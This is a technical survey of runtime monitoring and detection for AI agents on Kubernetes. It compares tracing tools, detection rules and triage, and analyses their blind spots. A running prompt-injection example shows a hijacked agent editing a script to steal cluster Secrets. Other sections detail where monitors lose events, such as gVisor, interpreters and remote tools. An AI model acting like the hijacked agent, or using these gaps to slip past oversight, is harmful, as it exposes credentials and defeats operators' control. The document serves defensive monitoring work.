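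In the running example, all three signals agree for Bash and Python. Both processes descend from the agent, started within 10 milliseconds of the tool call, and have `report.py` in their arguments. The token read is less clear because the model's response never mentioned the token, and the read came 310 milliseconds after the call, inside a 500-millisecond window but outside a 100-millisecond one. Only lineage reliably connects the read to the agent.

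Timing is even less helpful for long commands. In AgentSight's compilation test, which took about 92 seconds, most of the work must have happened long after any such window closed. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively" establish causes, but they don't explain what AgentSight does when the signals conflict, and didn't measure how often its links are correct.

The best evidence for AgentSight is its staged prompt injection, the C project with the poisoned web page. The 37 events left after merging covered the whole chain, from the fetch of the page to the outgoing data. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. This required both the goal from the prompts and the actions from the kernel. However, this was a single attack, and Zheng and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate for normal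 work.

### AgentLoupe: labels that follow files

AgentSight's method fails when an action happens much later in a process that the agent didn't start. *AgentLoupe*, presented at a workshop in autumn 2026, demonstrates this with a scheduled job. An agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the standard Linux program for running tasks at set times, then exits. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a network connection.

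Cron is not a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would discard these events. Even if AgentSight kept them, it couldn't link them to the tool call, because the delay is an hour and the longest time window is half a second. An ordinary kernel sensor would record the script and its connection, but the process tree would lead back to cron rather than the agent.

AgentLoupe solves this by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new prompt, it assigns a number to the thread that sent it, and the number then spreads by these rules:

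- A new process takes the label of its parent.
- A file takes the label of a process that writes to it.
- A process takes the label of a file that it opens or runs.
- A connection takes the label of the process that uses it to send data, and a process that receives the data takes the label of the connection.

In the scheduled-job test, the script file received a label when the agent wrote it. The file kept the label, so when cron later opened and ran the script in a separate process tree, the label passed to the new process and then to its connection. AgentLoupe could therefore group the connection with the request that had led to the script.

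Labels could easily spread too far. If a labelled process wrote to a shared log file, every program that later read the log could appear to be acting for the agent. AgentLoupe limits this with several rules: an independent prompt starts a new label, an older label can't replace a newer one, and a label from one session can't replace a label from another. When a rule blocks a transfer, AgentLoupe still records a link between the two labels, so an analyst can follow the connection without the software treating everything as one incident. Users can also set expiry times and exclude noisy files.

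Those recorded links would be useful if nobody noticed the poisoned `report.py` for a week. The next weekly run would have a new prompt and a new label, and its tool calls would not include the web page or the edit. When Python opened the script, AgentLoupe should find the previous week's label on the file and record a link to it. A second case study tested a similar pattern, in which one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced the later session's command to the session that wrote the instruction.

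However, a label may not identify a single tool call. The paper describes one label per model interaction, but in the scheduled-job case five interactions shared a label. In the running example, the fetch, the edit and the shell command might all share one. That label would lead an investigator to the right conversation, but they would still have to match on time and command to find `call_103`.

In Kubernetes, the labels would also be limited to a single node, because AgentLoupe stores them in that machine's kernel. If `report.py` were on shared storage and next week's pod started on a different node, the file would have no label there. An agent can also schedule work by creating a CronJob, a recurring task that Kubernetes runs in new pods. There might be no labelled file or process connecting those pods to the agent. As with a Deployment, the best evidence would be the audit entry for the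 request that created the CronJob.

*Agent-Warden* takes a similar approach without reading any prompts. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark to files and to processes that later read them. A mark therefore connects an event to the agent but not to a particular request. When a child process ends, it also passes its mark to its parent, so a parent can be marked even if it never used the child's output. A file loses its mark if the machine restarts or Linux removes the file's entry from its memory cache.

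The last step in the running example, linking Python's connection to the audit entry, is the same whichever tool the team uses. The API server doesn't record AgentLoupe's label or the trace identifier, so the team has to match the connection to the entry by pod name, source address and time. This is easy if only one process in the pod contacted the API server at that moment.

### How often the links are correct

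None of these tools has a published accuracy figure for links in ordinary agent sessions. *AgentLoupe* acknowledges that it has not measured its rates of false and missed links or the accuracy of the language model that analyses its traces. It calls for tests on sessions where researchers know the true chain of events.

*Agent-Warden* comes closest to such a test. Its developers ran a scripted task in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file that an unrelated process later read. Agent-Warden rebuilt the expected chain in all 120 runs, across two versions of the tool and two types of processor, so the marks reliably follow a path they were designed to follow. Because the developers checked only for the expected links, the test doesn't show how many innocent processes would pick up a mark on a busy node.

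A team could use the trace identifiers described above to measure the matching software's accuracy on its own cluster. It would turn on `TRACEPARENT`, run its agents as usual, and hide the identifiers from the software. Comparing the software's links with the identifiers would give both error rates, at least for commands that kept the variable.

### What the tools cost

AgentSight and AgentLoupe were both tested with Claude Code on three similar tasks. The table shows how much each tool increased completion time, and includes the results AgentLoupe's developers got when they tested AgentSight on their own machine.

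| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, retested | AgentLoupe without label passing | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | -0.1% | 7.7% |
| Runs per figure | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With so few runs, differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The negative figure must be noise, since monitoring can't make a compiler faster. The time taken to write code is especially variable because the agent spends much of it waiting for its model. AgentSight's 4.9% came from a difference of 1.1 seconds, which one slow reply could easily cause.

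Compiling gives a clearer comparison because it involves many file operations and few model requests. On a compile of about 23 seconds, full AgentLoupe took 1.8 seconds longer than the version without label passing. So label passing accounts for nearly all of AgentLoupe's overhead on this task, and an agent that builds software all day would be delayed this way repeatedly. *Agent-Warden* reports an overhead of 0.2 to 3.5% on a synthetic workload, but it doesn't read model traffic.

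### Several agents in one pod

Suppose the sales-report agent starts two sub-agents in the same process, and both run `python report.py` within half a second. The shells have the same parent, their times overlap and their commands are identical. ExecWeave would make no link, and any software that did would be guessing. Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight on six coding agents working together and collected 3,153 events after merging. They found that the agents were delaying each other by locking files, but they didn't report how many events AgentSight had assigned to the right agent.

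AgentLoupe could also mislabel processes. It attaches a new label to the thread that sends the prompt, but Node.js programs usually handle many conversations on one thread. If two sub-agents share a thread, a shell started for the first might receive the second one's label.

Trace identifiers handle this case best, because each shell gets its own copy of the variable. Claude Code also places a sub-agent's spans under the tool call that started it, so the trace shows which sub-agent ran which command. If identifiers aren't available, a team can give each task its own pod, as InfoQ's team did, and use the pod name to tell the tasks apart.

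Separating individual calls within a pod is harder. In principle, the agent's software could put each call in its own cgroup, a group of processes managed by the kernel, and all the call's descendants would normally stay there. *TideSand* (2026), which presents a system for running many agent sandboxes on one machine, adapted an earlier design that used such groups to control memory and processor use. The system couldn't create a group for each call when commands started inside an existing container, so it used one group for the whole sandbox.

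### Model traffic that the probes miss

AgentSight and AgentLoupe can read model traffic only if they find the functions that encrypt it. Many programs use a shared copy of the OpenSSL library, where the functions are easy to find. Claude Code and Node.js instead have an encryption library built into their program files, so a probe on the shared copy captures nothing from them. According to AgentSight's documentation, the current version finds the built-in library automatically when it launches the agent. But AgentSight needs the program file's location to attach to a copy of Claude Code that is already running.

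Containers add to the work because each image can have its own copy of the library. The probe must be attached to the right file in every container, and attached again after an upgrade. Programs written in Go usually need a different probe, since Go's standard library has its own encryption code and no `SSL_write` function. If an agent sends unencrypted requests to a gateway inside the cluster, those requests don't pass through an encryption library in the agent's process, so the gateway's log is the better source.

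A tool can also capture a message without recognising it. AgentLoupe identifies prompts by keywords that appear near the start of messages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so it might overlook a prompt in another provider's format. If it does, the transcript is missing and AgentLoupe assigns no new label, so the agent's later actions have either an outdated label or none. A team can check for this by sending a known prompt after each upgrade and looking for it in the log.

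### The privacy cost of reading prompts

A tool that reads prompts before encryption collects whatever employees tell their agents, along with any documents and code the agents send to the model. AgentSight stores this data locally by default. According to its documentation, the data can also include request headers, which often contain the key for the model provider's service. A company that uses a hosted model to analyse the traces also sends some of this content to another provider.

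The probe could collect more than conversations with the model. Python normally uses OpenSSL for encrypted connections, so a probe that covered every process in the sales-report pod could record the request for the Secrets. That would be excellent evidence, but the probe could also record the reply, which would put every password the script stole into the monitoring database.

Trace identifiers avoid this problem because they are random numbers with no content. OpenTelemetry advises against putting sensitive information in environment variables because other processes may be able to read them. A team that wants to know which employee made a request should keep the employee's name in the trace and pass only the trace identifier to the process.

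A sensor can make some useful links without reading prompts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, suggests a rule that flags any process that looks up a model provider's address and then starts a shell. Such a process is probably an agent, and the sensor can then follow its descendants. Analysing the encrypted traffic itself can be intrusive even without decrypting it, since research cited in the study inferred the topics of prompts from the size and timing of network packets.

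If a team turned on prompt capture for a pod only after an alert, files the agent had already written would have no labels, because AgentLoupe labels a file only if it recognised the prompt beforehand. AgentLoupe assigns labels in the kernel and reconstructs the conversations afterwards in a separate program. A modified version could therefore keep the labels and discard the text, but investigators would then have to work out the purpose of an action from the tool-call records.

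## Detection rules and alerts for agent misuse

A detection rule is a condition that software checks against incoming telemetry, and an alert is the message the software sends when an event meets that condition. Many rules for agents apply only to events that an agent caused, so the software must first be able to identify those events.

### Recognising an agent's processes

Linux doesn't label a process as an AI agent, so when Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules at Sysdig for three coding agents, they had to identify each one separately. Claude Code (a Bun program) and Codex CLI (written in Rust) have their own executables, so a rule can match their paths. Gemini CLI shares the Node interpreter's path with every other Node application on the machine, so a rule must also check the script's name or the process's ancestors.

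Once a sensor has found the agent's main process, it uses process lineage to identify the agent's other activity. Every shell, compiler and script that descends from the main process counts, whatever its file path.

For a custom agent in a container, the container provides better information than the executable path. The sales-report agent is probably a Python program, so its path is `/usr/bin/python`, the same as for `report.py`. But the team knows which image contains the agent and which service account it uses, and can put a label on the pod that a sensor such as Tetragon adds to each event. Inside the pod, a rule can still use lineage to separate an administrator's commands from the agent's, because a shell opened with `kubectl exec` doesn't descend from the agent.

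An agent run by an intruder matches none of these descriptions. Elastic lists signs that an agent rather than a person is behind an intrusion, such as repeating a command seconds after it succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed one. It recommends using these signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking.

### Sysdig's four rules for coding agents

Hernández and Lo Prete chose four behaviours that a sensor can observe through system calls. They wrote the rules for developers' machines, build systems and clusters, and each rule works somewhat differently in a pod.

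| Behaviour | What triggers the alert | What changes in a pod |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A package manager, download tool or installer starts a process that matches an agent's installation | The image normally contains the agent already, so an installation in a running pod is unusual |
| Outside access to agent configuration | A process outside the agent's family reads or writes a directory such as `~/.claude/` | A custom agent may keep its keys elsewhere, including in environment variables |
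| Sensitive file reads | The agent or a descendant reads a file such as a stored credential | The list of files should include the service-account token |
| Disabled safety controls | An agent starts with a flag that turns off approval prompts or its sandbox | An unattended agent may need the flag, so the alert could fire at every start |

The configuration directories are worth protecting because they contain tokens for the model provider's service and records of past sessions, and any program running as the same user can read them. The last rule fires before the agent has done anything. In a cluster, a team can check for the flag even earlier by reviewing the pod's specification before deployment.

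The rules detect what an agent does after a prompt injection, not the injection itself. The injection takes effect inside the model, where the kernel can't observe it, but a hijacked agent still has to open files and start programs to do harm. One rule on sensitive files therefore covers attacks from a poisoned web page, a malicious MCP server or a hidden comment in a code repository, though the alert doesn't show which of these was the source. Prempti's rules, by comparison, check the tool call before it runs but not what the resulting program does.

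Of the four rules, only the sensitive-file rule could detect the theft in the running example. It would also fire on a legitimate report, which requires reading the same token to fetch the database password. An exception for that read would silence the alert in both cases.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which presents a security design for agents on Kubernetes, suggests having Tetragon kill any process that tries to open a service-account token in a sandbox that shouldn't have one. A pod that never contacts the API server needs no token, so a team can turn off the token and treat any attempt to open its path as suspicious, without exceptions.

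### Why exempting trusted agents is risky

Ordinary work by coding agents also sets off older rules. The security company Sophos examined seven days of telemetry from its Windows software in June 2026 and found that some agent activity looked the same as an active attacker's. This activity included decrypting browser credentials, listing the contents of Windows' credential store and writing to the startup folder (The Hacker News, 2026). Sophos doesn't call the agents malicious and reasonably considers the rules to be working as designed, but somebody still has to examine the alerts.

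The obvious remedy is to exempt approved agents and everything they start. Unfortunately, a hijacked agent is still an approved agent, and so the exemption would cover the attack as well. Elastic recommends keeping alerts on for four outcomes even when an approved agent is the parent:

- A data-processing program or web service starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder.
- A process collects credentials from environment variables, files or text searches.
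- Someone uses those credentials, for example to read Secrets or open a shell in a pod.
- A new program, or one related to an agent, contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding or splitting data.

Elastic allows exceptions for noisy but routine activity, such as repeated package installations on a build machine. In the running example, only the third outcome stands out, because the agent's shell and the token read are part of its normal work and the pod contacts the API server every week.

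Activity that looks serious can have an innocent explanation. In July 2026, Elastic investigated a Mac on which shells running under Claude Code had logged in to a web address from a free tunnelling service. Such services give a program on a private machine a public address. The session then opened a second tunnel and installed startup items to keep the connection alive. Claude Code had been running with a flag that reduced approval prompts. These records could have come from an intruder setting up remote access or from a developer who wanted to check a dashboard from elsewhere.

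Reputation services had flagged the tunnelling domains, but both attackers and developers use them, so the labels didn't show whether the activity was malicious. No single rule covered the whole sequence. One related alert was for a command that printed Claude Code's own login token, which turned out to be documented behaviour. Elastic advises keeping such alerts and recording both the malicious and benign explanations when the evidence supports both. In a cluster that records prompts and tool calls, an analyst could at least check whether the user had asked for a tunnel.

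### A rule for the stolen Secrets

The sales-report agent has a narrow job, so a useful rule can be short. Suppose the only Secret it needs is called `report-db`. In plain pseudocode, the rule would be:

```
for each new auditID in the Kubernetes audit log:
    if the account is "system:serviceaccount:sales:report-agent"
    and the request path contains "/secrets"
    and not (the verb is "get" and the request path is
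             "/api/v1/namespaces/sales/secrets/report-db"):

        send a high-severity alert with the auditID,
            pod name and source address
        attach any process in that pod that opened the token or
            connected to the API server in the previous 5 seconds
```

The rule exempts one request and sends an alert for every other request that involves Secrets. It would fire on the theft, where the verb is `list`, and also if the script fetched the Secrets one at a time. It handles each `auditID` once to avoid duplicate alerts. It doesn't check the response, so a refused attempt also produces an alert.

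The process search helps the analyst but isn't a condition for the alert. If it were, the alert wouldn't fire when a kernel event was lost or when a thief used the token from a different pod.

This rule will produce a false alert if a developer changes the report to use a second password, which adding the new path will fix. It will miss a script that fetches `report-db` as usual and then misuses it. Pod creation can also expose Secrets and needs a separate rule.

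The pseudocode also suggests a better permission, which is to limit the account to reading one named Secret. Kubernetes lets an administrator do this, and the API server would then have refused the `list` request. The rule would still be worth keeping, because a refused request for every Secret is good evidence that something is wrong with the agent.

Some cloud providers supply rules for both the agent's environment and the systems around it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes detectors for malicious programs, container escapes and reverse shells (shells that connect out to an attacker's machine). Separate detectors check audit logs for signs such as excessive permission denials and suspicious token creation.

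### Single events, baselines and sequences

The rule above needs only one audit entry. A baseline rule compares an event with the agent's normal behavior, and a sequence rule requires several events in a certain order.

| Kind of rule | Example for the sales-report agent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single event | Its account lists Secrets | Easy to test and explain | Someone has to know in advance what to forbid |
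| Baseline | Its account uses the verb `list` for the first time | Can detect misuse that nobody anticipated | Also fires when the agent's job changes |
| Sequence | It fetches an unfamiliar page, edits a script, runs it and then lists Secrets | Can detect harm in a series of permitted steps | Needs records of every step, in the right order |

Willbanks (2026) argues in *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect* that single events are not enough to detect misuse, because each action looks normal when an agent uses valid credentials and approved tools. Willbanks writes for Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics. The argument is persuasive for an agent with broad permissions, but much less so for the sales-report agent, because even a single `list` request from it is abnormal.

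### Whether baselines work for agents

Hernández and Lo Prete describe behavioural profiling as promising but still an open challenge. They compare agents to people at a keyboard rather than to conventional software, because an agent's choices depend on its prompt.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises companies to establish a baseline for each agent and to raise an alert when the agent deviates from it by more than a set threshold. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends building baselines from Kubernetes audit logs, filtered to the agents' accounts. New verbs, new namespaces and abnormal request rates would then trigger alerts.

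These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Hernández and Lo Prete are writing about coding agents and their system calls. A coding agent might run a different set of programs every day for a year, but it may have no reason to contact the Kubernetes API server, so its first request there would be a clear deviation. The sales-report agent might make twelve identical requests for `report-db` in twelve weeks of normal work, so a team wouldn't need statistics to notice that a request for every Secret is new.

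The usefulness of a baseline depends as much on which records it uses as on which agent it covers. An agent's commands can vary a great deal for the same task, while the accounts, namespaces and destinations stay the same. A general-purpose operations agent is harder to baseline because it may visit a new namespace whenever something breaks there. A baseline for this kind of agent would produce the most false alerts during an outage, when analysts have the least time to review them.

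Even a narrow agent's baseline can be misleading. If the learning period includes the week in which the agent followed the poisoned page, the theft will count as normal behaviour. A quarterly task will look new if the baseline covers only a month. A new model, prompt or tool can suddenly change an agent's behaviour, so a team should record those versions with the baseline and expect to rebuild it after a change.

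The rate of denied requests is another possible baseline. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a sudden rise in denied calls at a gateway as a strong sign of an injection attempt in progress. An alert on this rise won't detect misuse by an agent that stays within its permissions, as the agents in the AISI incident did.

AWS also recommends capturing forensic data from an anomalous agent, then automatically isolating it within minutes by revoking its credentials. How far to automate this depends on the harm done by stopping an agent by mistake, which could range from delaying a weekly sales report to prolonging a production database failure that the agent was repairing.

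### Project Quarry and rules over sequences

In October 2026 Cisco released Project Quarry, an open-source tool and rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a series of harmless-looking actions, according to *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026). The tool can analyse stored logs or check agents while they run.

Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* describes a rule for stolen credentials. An agent may read a file of passwords, and it may send a request to an outside server, but the rule fires if the second action comes within four steps of the first. Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a simple program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. In simplified form, this rule would run as follows:

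1. The automaton waits for the agent to read a secret.
2. When the agent does so, the automaton starts counting the agent's next steps.
3. If the agent contacts an outside server within four steps, Quarry reports a match.
4. If four steps pass without such a request, the automaton returns to waiting.

Quarry builds the automaton when it loads a rule, so it can reject a rule with syntax or logic errors before it reads any session. Rules can also use classifiers and language models to judge whether text contains suspicious instructions, while exact checks handle commands, matching text and the order of events. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*, reports that Quarry returns the specific actions and text behind each match, so an analyst can check why the rule matched. Quarry doesn't block anything itself, but other software can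 use its results to do so.

A longer window catches slower misuse but produces more false alerts. Suppose that 5% of an agent's steps are legitimate requests to outside servers, occurring at random. After a harmless read of a secret, the chance of at least one such request in the next *k* steps is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or about 19% for four steps and 92% for fifty. A fifty-step window would therefore flag most harmless reads, while a four-step window would miss an agent that took five steps between the read and the request.

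Elastic makes the related objection that sequence rules are easier to evade than rules for a single lasting outcome. An attack can also span multiple sessions. In the running example, the altered `report.py` would steal the Secrets again a week later, in a session with no poisoned page and no edit. A sequence rule that required all the steps would miss the second theft, but the single-event rule would detect both.

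Quarry's credential rule would probably miss the first theft too. Goodtech lists Quarry's inputs as messages, tool calls, command results and MCP exchanges. Python reads the token and contacts the API server inside one shell command, so neither action appears as a separate tool call. A rule could instead match a page fetch followed by an edit and a shell command, but coding agents routinely perform that sequence in normal work.

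Detecting the theft as a sequence therefore requires kernel or audit events alongside the tool calls. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, a tool that uses eBPF for this purpose. Like AgentSight, it observes application libraries and the kernel, but it can also enforce rules from inside the kernel.

Sequence rules also need a common way to represent events. An agent can read the same file through a shell command, a file-reading tool or one field of a larger request. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents' behaviour, converts all of these into the same type of event, so a rule needs only one condition for reading a file. VIGIL also treats its list of tool calls as complete, so a rule can flag a payment as unapproved if the list contains no earlier approval. That inference is unsafe with kernel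 events, because a sensor may have lost the relevant one.

Antipov notes that Cisco had not yet run Quarry on the real logs of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion. Cisco instead used the published timeline to work out where the tool might have detected the attack. That is a reasonable way to design rules, but the timeline leaves out most of the ordinary activity that would have produced false matches.

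### How many false alerts to expect

A rule can be very accurate and still overwhelm a security team if it examines enough events. Hernández and Lo Prete's captured session contained 64 `execve` events in 10 seconds. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 agents each worked at this rate for eight hours a day:

- One agent would produce 6.4 events a second, or 184,320 in 28,800 seconds.
- All 1,000 agents would produce about 184 million events a day.
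- At one false alert per million events, the team would receive about 184 false alerts a day.

The 64 events came in a burst, so the total is far too high for most agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a model or a person. If the average rate were a tenth of the burst rate, the same rule would produce about 18 false alerts a day. But a team usually has many rules, and their false alerts add up.

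Elastic has advertised that its security team cut the time to assess an alert from 30 minutes to under three. Assessing 184 alerts would take 92 hours at 30 minutes each, more than a full working day for eleven people, and about nine hours at three minutes each.

Real attacks are also rare compared with false alerts. If the rule detected one real incident a month, that alert would be among roughly 5,500 false ones. An analyst who has already dismissed thousands of alerts could easily dismiss the real one.

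To keep false alerts to five a day at the burst rate, the rule could make only one error in about 37 million events. It is easier to examine fewer events than to reach that accuracy. The rule for the stolen Secrets ignores process executions and might examine a single audit entry in a normal week. Grouping alerts also helps, because false alerts tend to have common causes. A build that runs the same harmless command 50 times can produce 50 alerts, which an analyst can resolve with one decision.

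### Triage by language models

Triage means deciding which alerts deserve investigation. Elastic's Attack Discovery uses a language model to combine related alerts from different machines into a description of one attack. Elastic demonstrated it by replaying the July 2026 intrusion with mock data based on public reports. Hugging Face, the victim, has credited its own triage system with detecting the real campaign. Another Elastic rule has a model assess the chain of alerts on a single machine.

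Cisco reported results from a conference network in February 2026, where its triage agent examined 179 incidents, dismissed 176 as false positives and escalated three. That left far fewer incidents to review, and Cisco says the dismissals were correct. However, the incidents came from conventional network monitoring, not AI agents. The counts also can't show how the system would have handled a subtle attack, since a system that missed one would produce similar numbers.

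The cost depends mainly on how much the model reads. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure usage). If each of the 184 daily alerts came with 20,000 tokens of context, triage would cost about $3.70 a day. If the model read all 184 million events at 100 tokens each, it would cost about $18,400 a day. These prices are assumptions, but the ratio is why rules usually filter events before a model reads them. AgentSight similarly merges events before passing them to its judging model.

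**Injected text in logs.** A triage model, like the agents it monitors, can't reliably separate instructions from data. Attackers can put text into many of the fields it reads, including command arguments, file names and the user agent in an audit entry. Tool results are the most exposed, since they can contain whole documents written by strangers. In the running example, a triage model that received the full tool-call records would read the same page that had hijacked the sales-report agent.

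Text can mislead a model without hostile intent. The commands on the Mac that Elastic investigated contained the Russian word for "check", which seemed to suggest where the activity came from. Elastic listed the word among the details that made the session look suspicious at first glance, but did not treat it as evidence of who was responsible.

A team can limit the damage by giving the triage model structured fields first, such as the account, verb and destination, and withholding free text unless the model needs it. The model should have no credentials to change the cluster. It can group alerts and move some up the queue, but it shouldn't be able to close a high-severity alert without a person's approval. People can also review a random sample of the alerts it dismisses. Of these measures, only this review would show how often the model is wrong.

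### Published detection rates

A team choosing between rules would want to know what share of misuse each one detects and how often it fires on harmless activity. Hernández and Lo Prete give neither figure for Sysdig's four rules, though they say they tuned the rules on production workloads. Elastic names the rules that fired on the Mac but gives no rates, and it doesn't claim that its rules would have covered the whole July 2026 intrusion.

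Palo Alto Networks claims that its Cortex XDR One, launched in October 2026, reduces false positives by up to 95%. According to Mills (2026), in *Cortex XDR One Takes On Cisco AI Defense*, that figure comes from the company's own testing. It is less useful than it looks because it describes the best case and because a product can reduce false alerts simply by detecting less.

Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* reports that an open collection of detection rules covers 78 of the 85 attack techniques (91.8%) in the SAFE-MCP catalogue. At least one rule addresses each of the 78 techniques, but a rule may recognise only one version of a technique, so the percentage doesn't measure how many attacks the rules detect.

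Academic results are more explicit but don't transfer easily to a production cluster. Bobadilla and colleagues exposed 44 of 49 cases of cheating, but with so few cases the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 96%. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a single staged attack, which isn't enough to estimate a rate.

A team can measure false alerts on its own agents by letting a new rule record matches without notifying anyone. The test needs many sessions. If a rule never fires in 1,000 harmless sessions, its true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 agents that each run 20 sessions a day, that could mean up to 60 false alerts a day. Showing that there would be fewer than five a day would take about 12,000 harmless sessions without a match.

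Those agents would complete 12,000 sessions in less than a day, but a full week would be a fairer test because it would include more kinds of work. Detection needs a separate test in which the team performs the forbidden action itself. For the sales-report agent, the team could create a test namespace containing only fake Secrets, list them from a pod identical to the agent's, and check that the alert arrives.

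## Where the signals are missing

A detection rule can't fire on an unrecorded event. Wrong settings and full buffers cause some gaps in coverage, but the largest gaps depend on where the agent's code runs. It may run inside a process that is already running, on another company's server, in a sandbox with its own kernel, or on a machine where the customer can't install a sensor.

### Code inside a running interpreter

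Agents that analyse data often keep a Python interpreter open so that the results of one step are available in the next. The agent's software passes each piece of code to the interpreter as text, and Python runs it without an `execve`. If an agent runs 30 pieces of code in a session, a sensor that records only process executions may report only the start of Python. The theft by the sales-report agent was easier to narrow down because `python report.py` produced an event containing the script's name.

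File and network events fill much of this gap. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* points out that nearly everything an agent does, including reading a file or opening a connection, ends in a system call. A sensor that records file opens would report a read of the service-account token whether the code came from a script or was typed into an open interpreter. But it would attribute every read in the session to the same process, so an analyst would have to compare times to find which of the 30 pieces of code was responsible. Some kernel interfaces also do work without the system calls that a sensor hooks. The maintainers' remedy is to attach to the kernel's security checks (the LSM hooks), which that work still has to pass.

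Work that stays in the interpreter's memory leaves nothing useful in the kernel's records. If an agent changed a sales figure before writing the report, the sensor would record the write but not the change. If argument recording is turned on, the tool-call record is unusually useful here, because the argument is the code itself rather than the name of a script. Python also has audit hooks, which call a function the developer chooses when the interpreter compiles code, opens a file or makes a connection. They run inside the monitored process, so they are about as trustworthy as a callback in the agent's framework.

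Google Cloud's *Container Threat Detection overview* describes another approach, a service that monitors GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes. Besides kernel events, the service collects the Bash and Python scripts that containers execute and uses a machine-learning model to identify malicious code. In the running example, the script could reveal far more than the name `report.py`, but the theft might differ from a normal report by only one line. A team should test whether the service collects code that an agent passes to an interpreter that is already running. Several of the service's other detectors look for particular commands, so they cover work done through a shell better than work done in Python.

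The agent's developers can avoid the problem by starting a new interpreter for each piece of code. Every step then produces an execution event and can carry its own trace identifier. But Python has to start and reload its data each time, which may be too slow for an agent that works with large tables.

### Tools on other servers

When an agent calls a tool on a remote MCP server, any processes the call starts run on that server. If the company runs the server, it can install a sensor there and use the trace identifier in the MCP request to match tool calls to process executions. If another company runs it, the customer can see only the request, the reply and the network connection. The operator's logs show what the server did with the data, so a contract that gives the customer access to them is more useful than another sensor in the cluster.

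Code that runs in a model provider's hosted sandbox leaves a similar gap, so the customer should store the provider's responses. The customer can also limit what the agent sends to the sandbox, for example by keeping company passwords out so that an unrecorded program there can't use them.

Some companies leave running their agents entirely to a cloud provider. *AI Agent Security Framework on GKE* (Hirschberg, 2026) discusses Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder, which runs agents without giving the customer a cluster or nodes. The customer can't record system calls and has to rely on Google's audit logs of API requests. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells runtime sensors and so has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, but the limit follows directly from Google's control of the machines.

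The audit logs also need work before they are a good substitute. Hirschberg advises customers to turn on Data Access logs for each service an agent uses, such as Vertex AI, BigQuery, Cloud Storage and Secret Manager. Without them, the log may show that an agent authenticated but not what data it read. For agents on GKE, Google now lets administrators grant cloud permissions directly to a Kubernetes service account, which appears in the log as a long identifier beginning with `principal://` instead of an email address. A rule that matches only the older email format will miss those agents even though the entries exist.

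### Containers with their own kernel

Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists agents that generate and execute code, often without supervision, among the workloads that need more isolation than an ordinary container provides. GKE offers two kinds of sandbox, gVisor and microVMs. gVisor is a program that reimplements most of the Linux kernel's interface and handles most of a container's system calls itself. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete Linux kernel, and GKE runs each pod in one using the open-source Kata Containers software.

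Both kinds of sandbox remove most of what a node sensor normally records. gVisor intercepts events before they reach the underlying operating system, where Falco's kernel module and eBPF probe would collect them (InfoQ, 2022). If the sales-report agent ran under gVisor, Bash and Python would start inside the sandbox and the node's kernel would handle no `execve` for either. The sensor could still record gVisor's own system calls, but these don't identify the sandboxed program that caused them.

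A team can find the affected pods by checking each pod's RuntimeClass, the Kubernetes setting that selects a sandbox. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* recommends this over running a command in the pod, because malicious or faulty software there could produce a false result. To verify the isolation, the guide suggests comparing the kernel versions of the pod and the node. In its example, the version is `4.19.0-gvisor` in the pod and `6.12.94+` on the node.

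### gVisor's event stream

gVisor can report the missing events itself, since it handles the system calls. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* documents trace points for every system call and for other important events, such as the start of a container. The stream works as follows:

1. An administrator supplies a configuration that lists the trace points to use and the extra fields to include, such as the process name or container ID.
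2. A program in the sandbox makes one of the listed calls, and gVisor creates an event.
3. gVisor sends the event through a local socket to a monitoring process outside the sandbox. One such process can serve every sandbox on the machine.
4. The monitoring process compares the event with its policies and can raise an alert or kill the container.

*Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) describes an attacker who takes over a web server, writes a script and makes it executable. The monitor raises an alert because a web server doesn't normally do that. The same rule would work poorly for a coding agent, which may routinely create executable scripts.

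The stream has some advantages over kernel events. Voznika notes that it can resolve a file reference to its full path and attach a container ID to each event. It can also identify processes that someone started in the container from outside, which would help an analyst tell an administrator's `kubectl exec` session from the agent's own commands.

It is hard to find a sensor that accepts the stream. Falco added support in version 0.32.1 and removed it in version 0.44.0, so the advice in Voznika's announcement, which presents Falco as the ready-made option, is out of date. When Falco's developers deprecated the feature in version 0.43.0, they wrote that few people appeared to use it and that gVisor didn't supply enough information to build every type of event that Falco's kernel drivers produce. The feature also made Falco harder to build and maintain.

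A team that upgrades will at least notice the change, because Falco won't start if its configuration still contains the gVisor settings. If the team deletes those settings, Falco starts but gets no events from the sandboxes. A team that stays on the old version keeps the events but has to find later fixes separately, including one for a crash on nodes with version 2.3.0 of containerd, the software that runs the containers.

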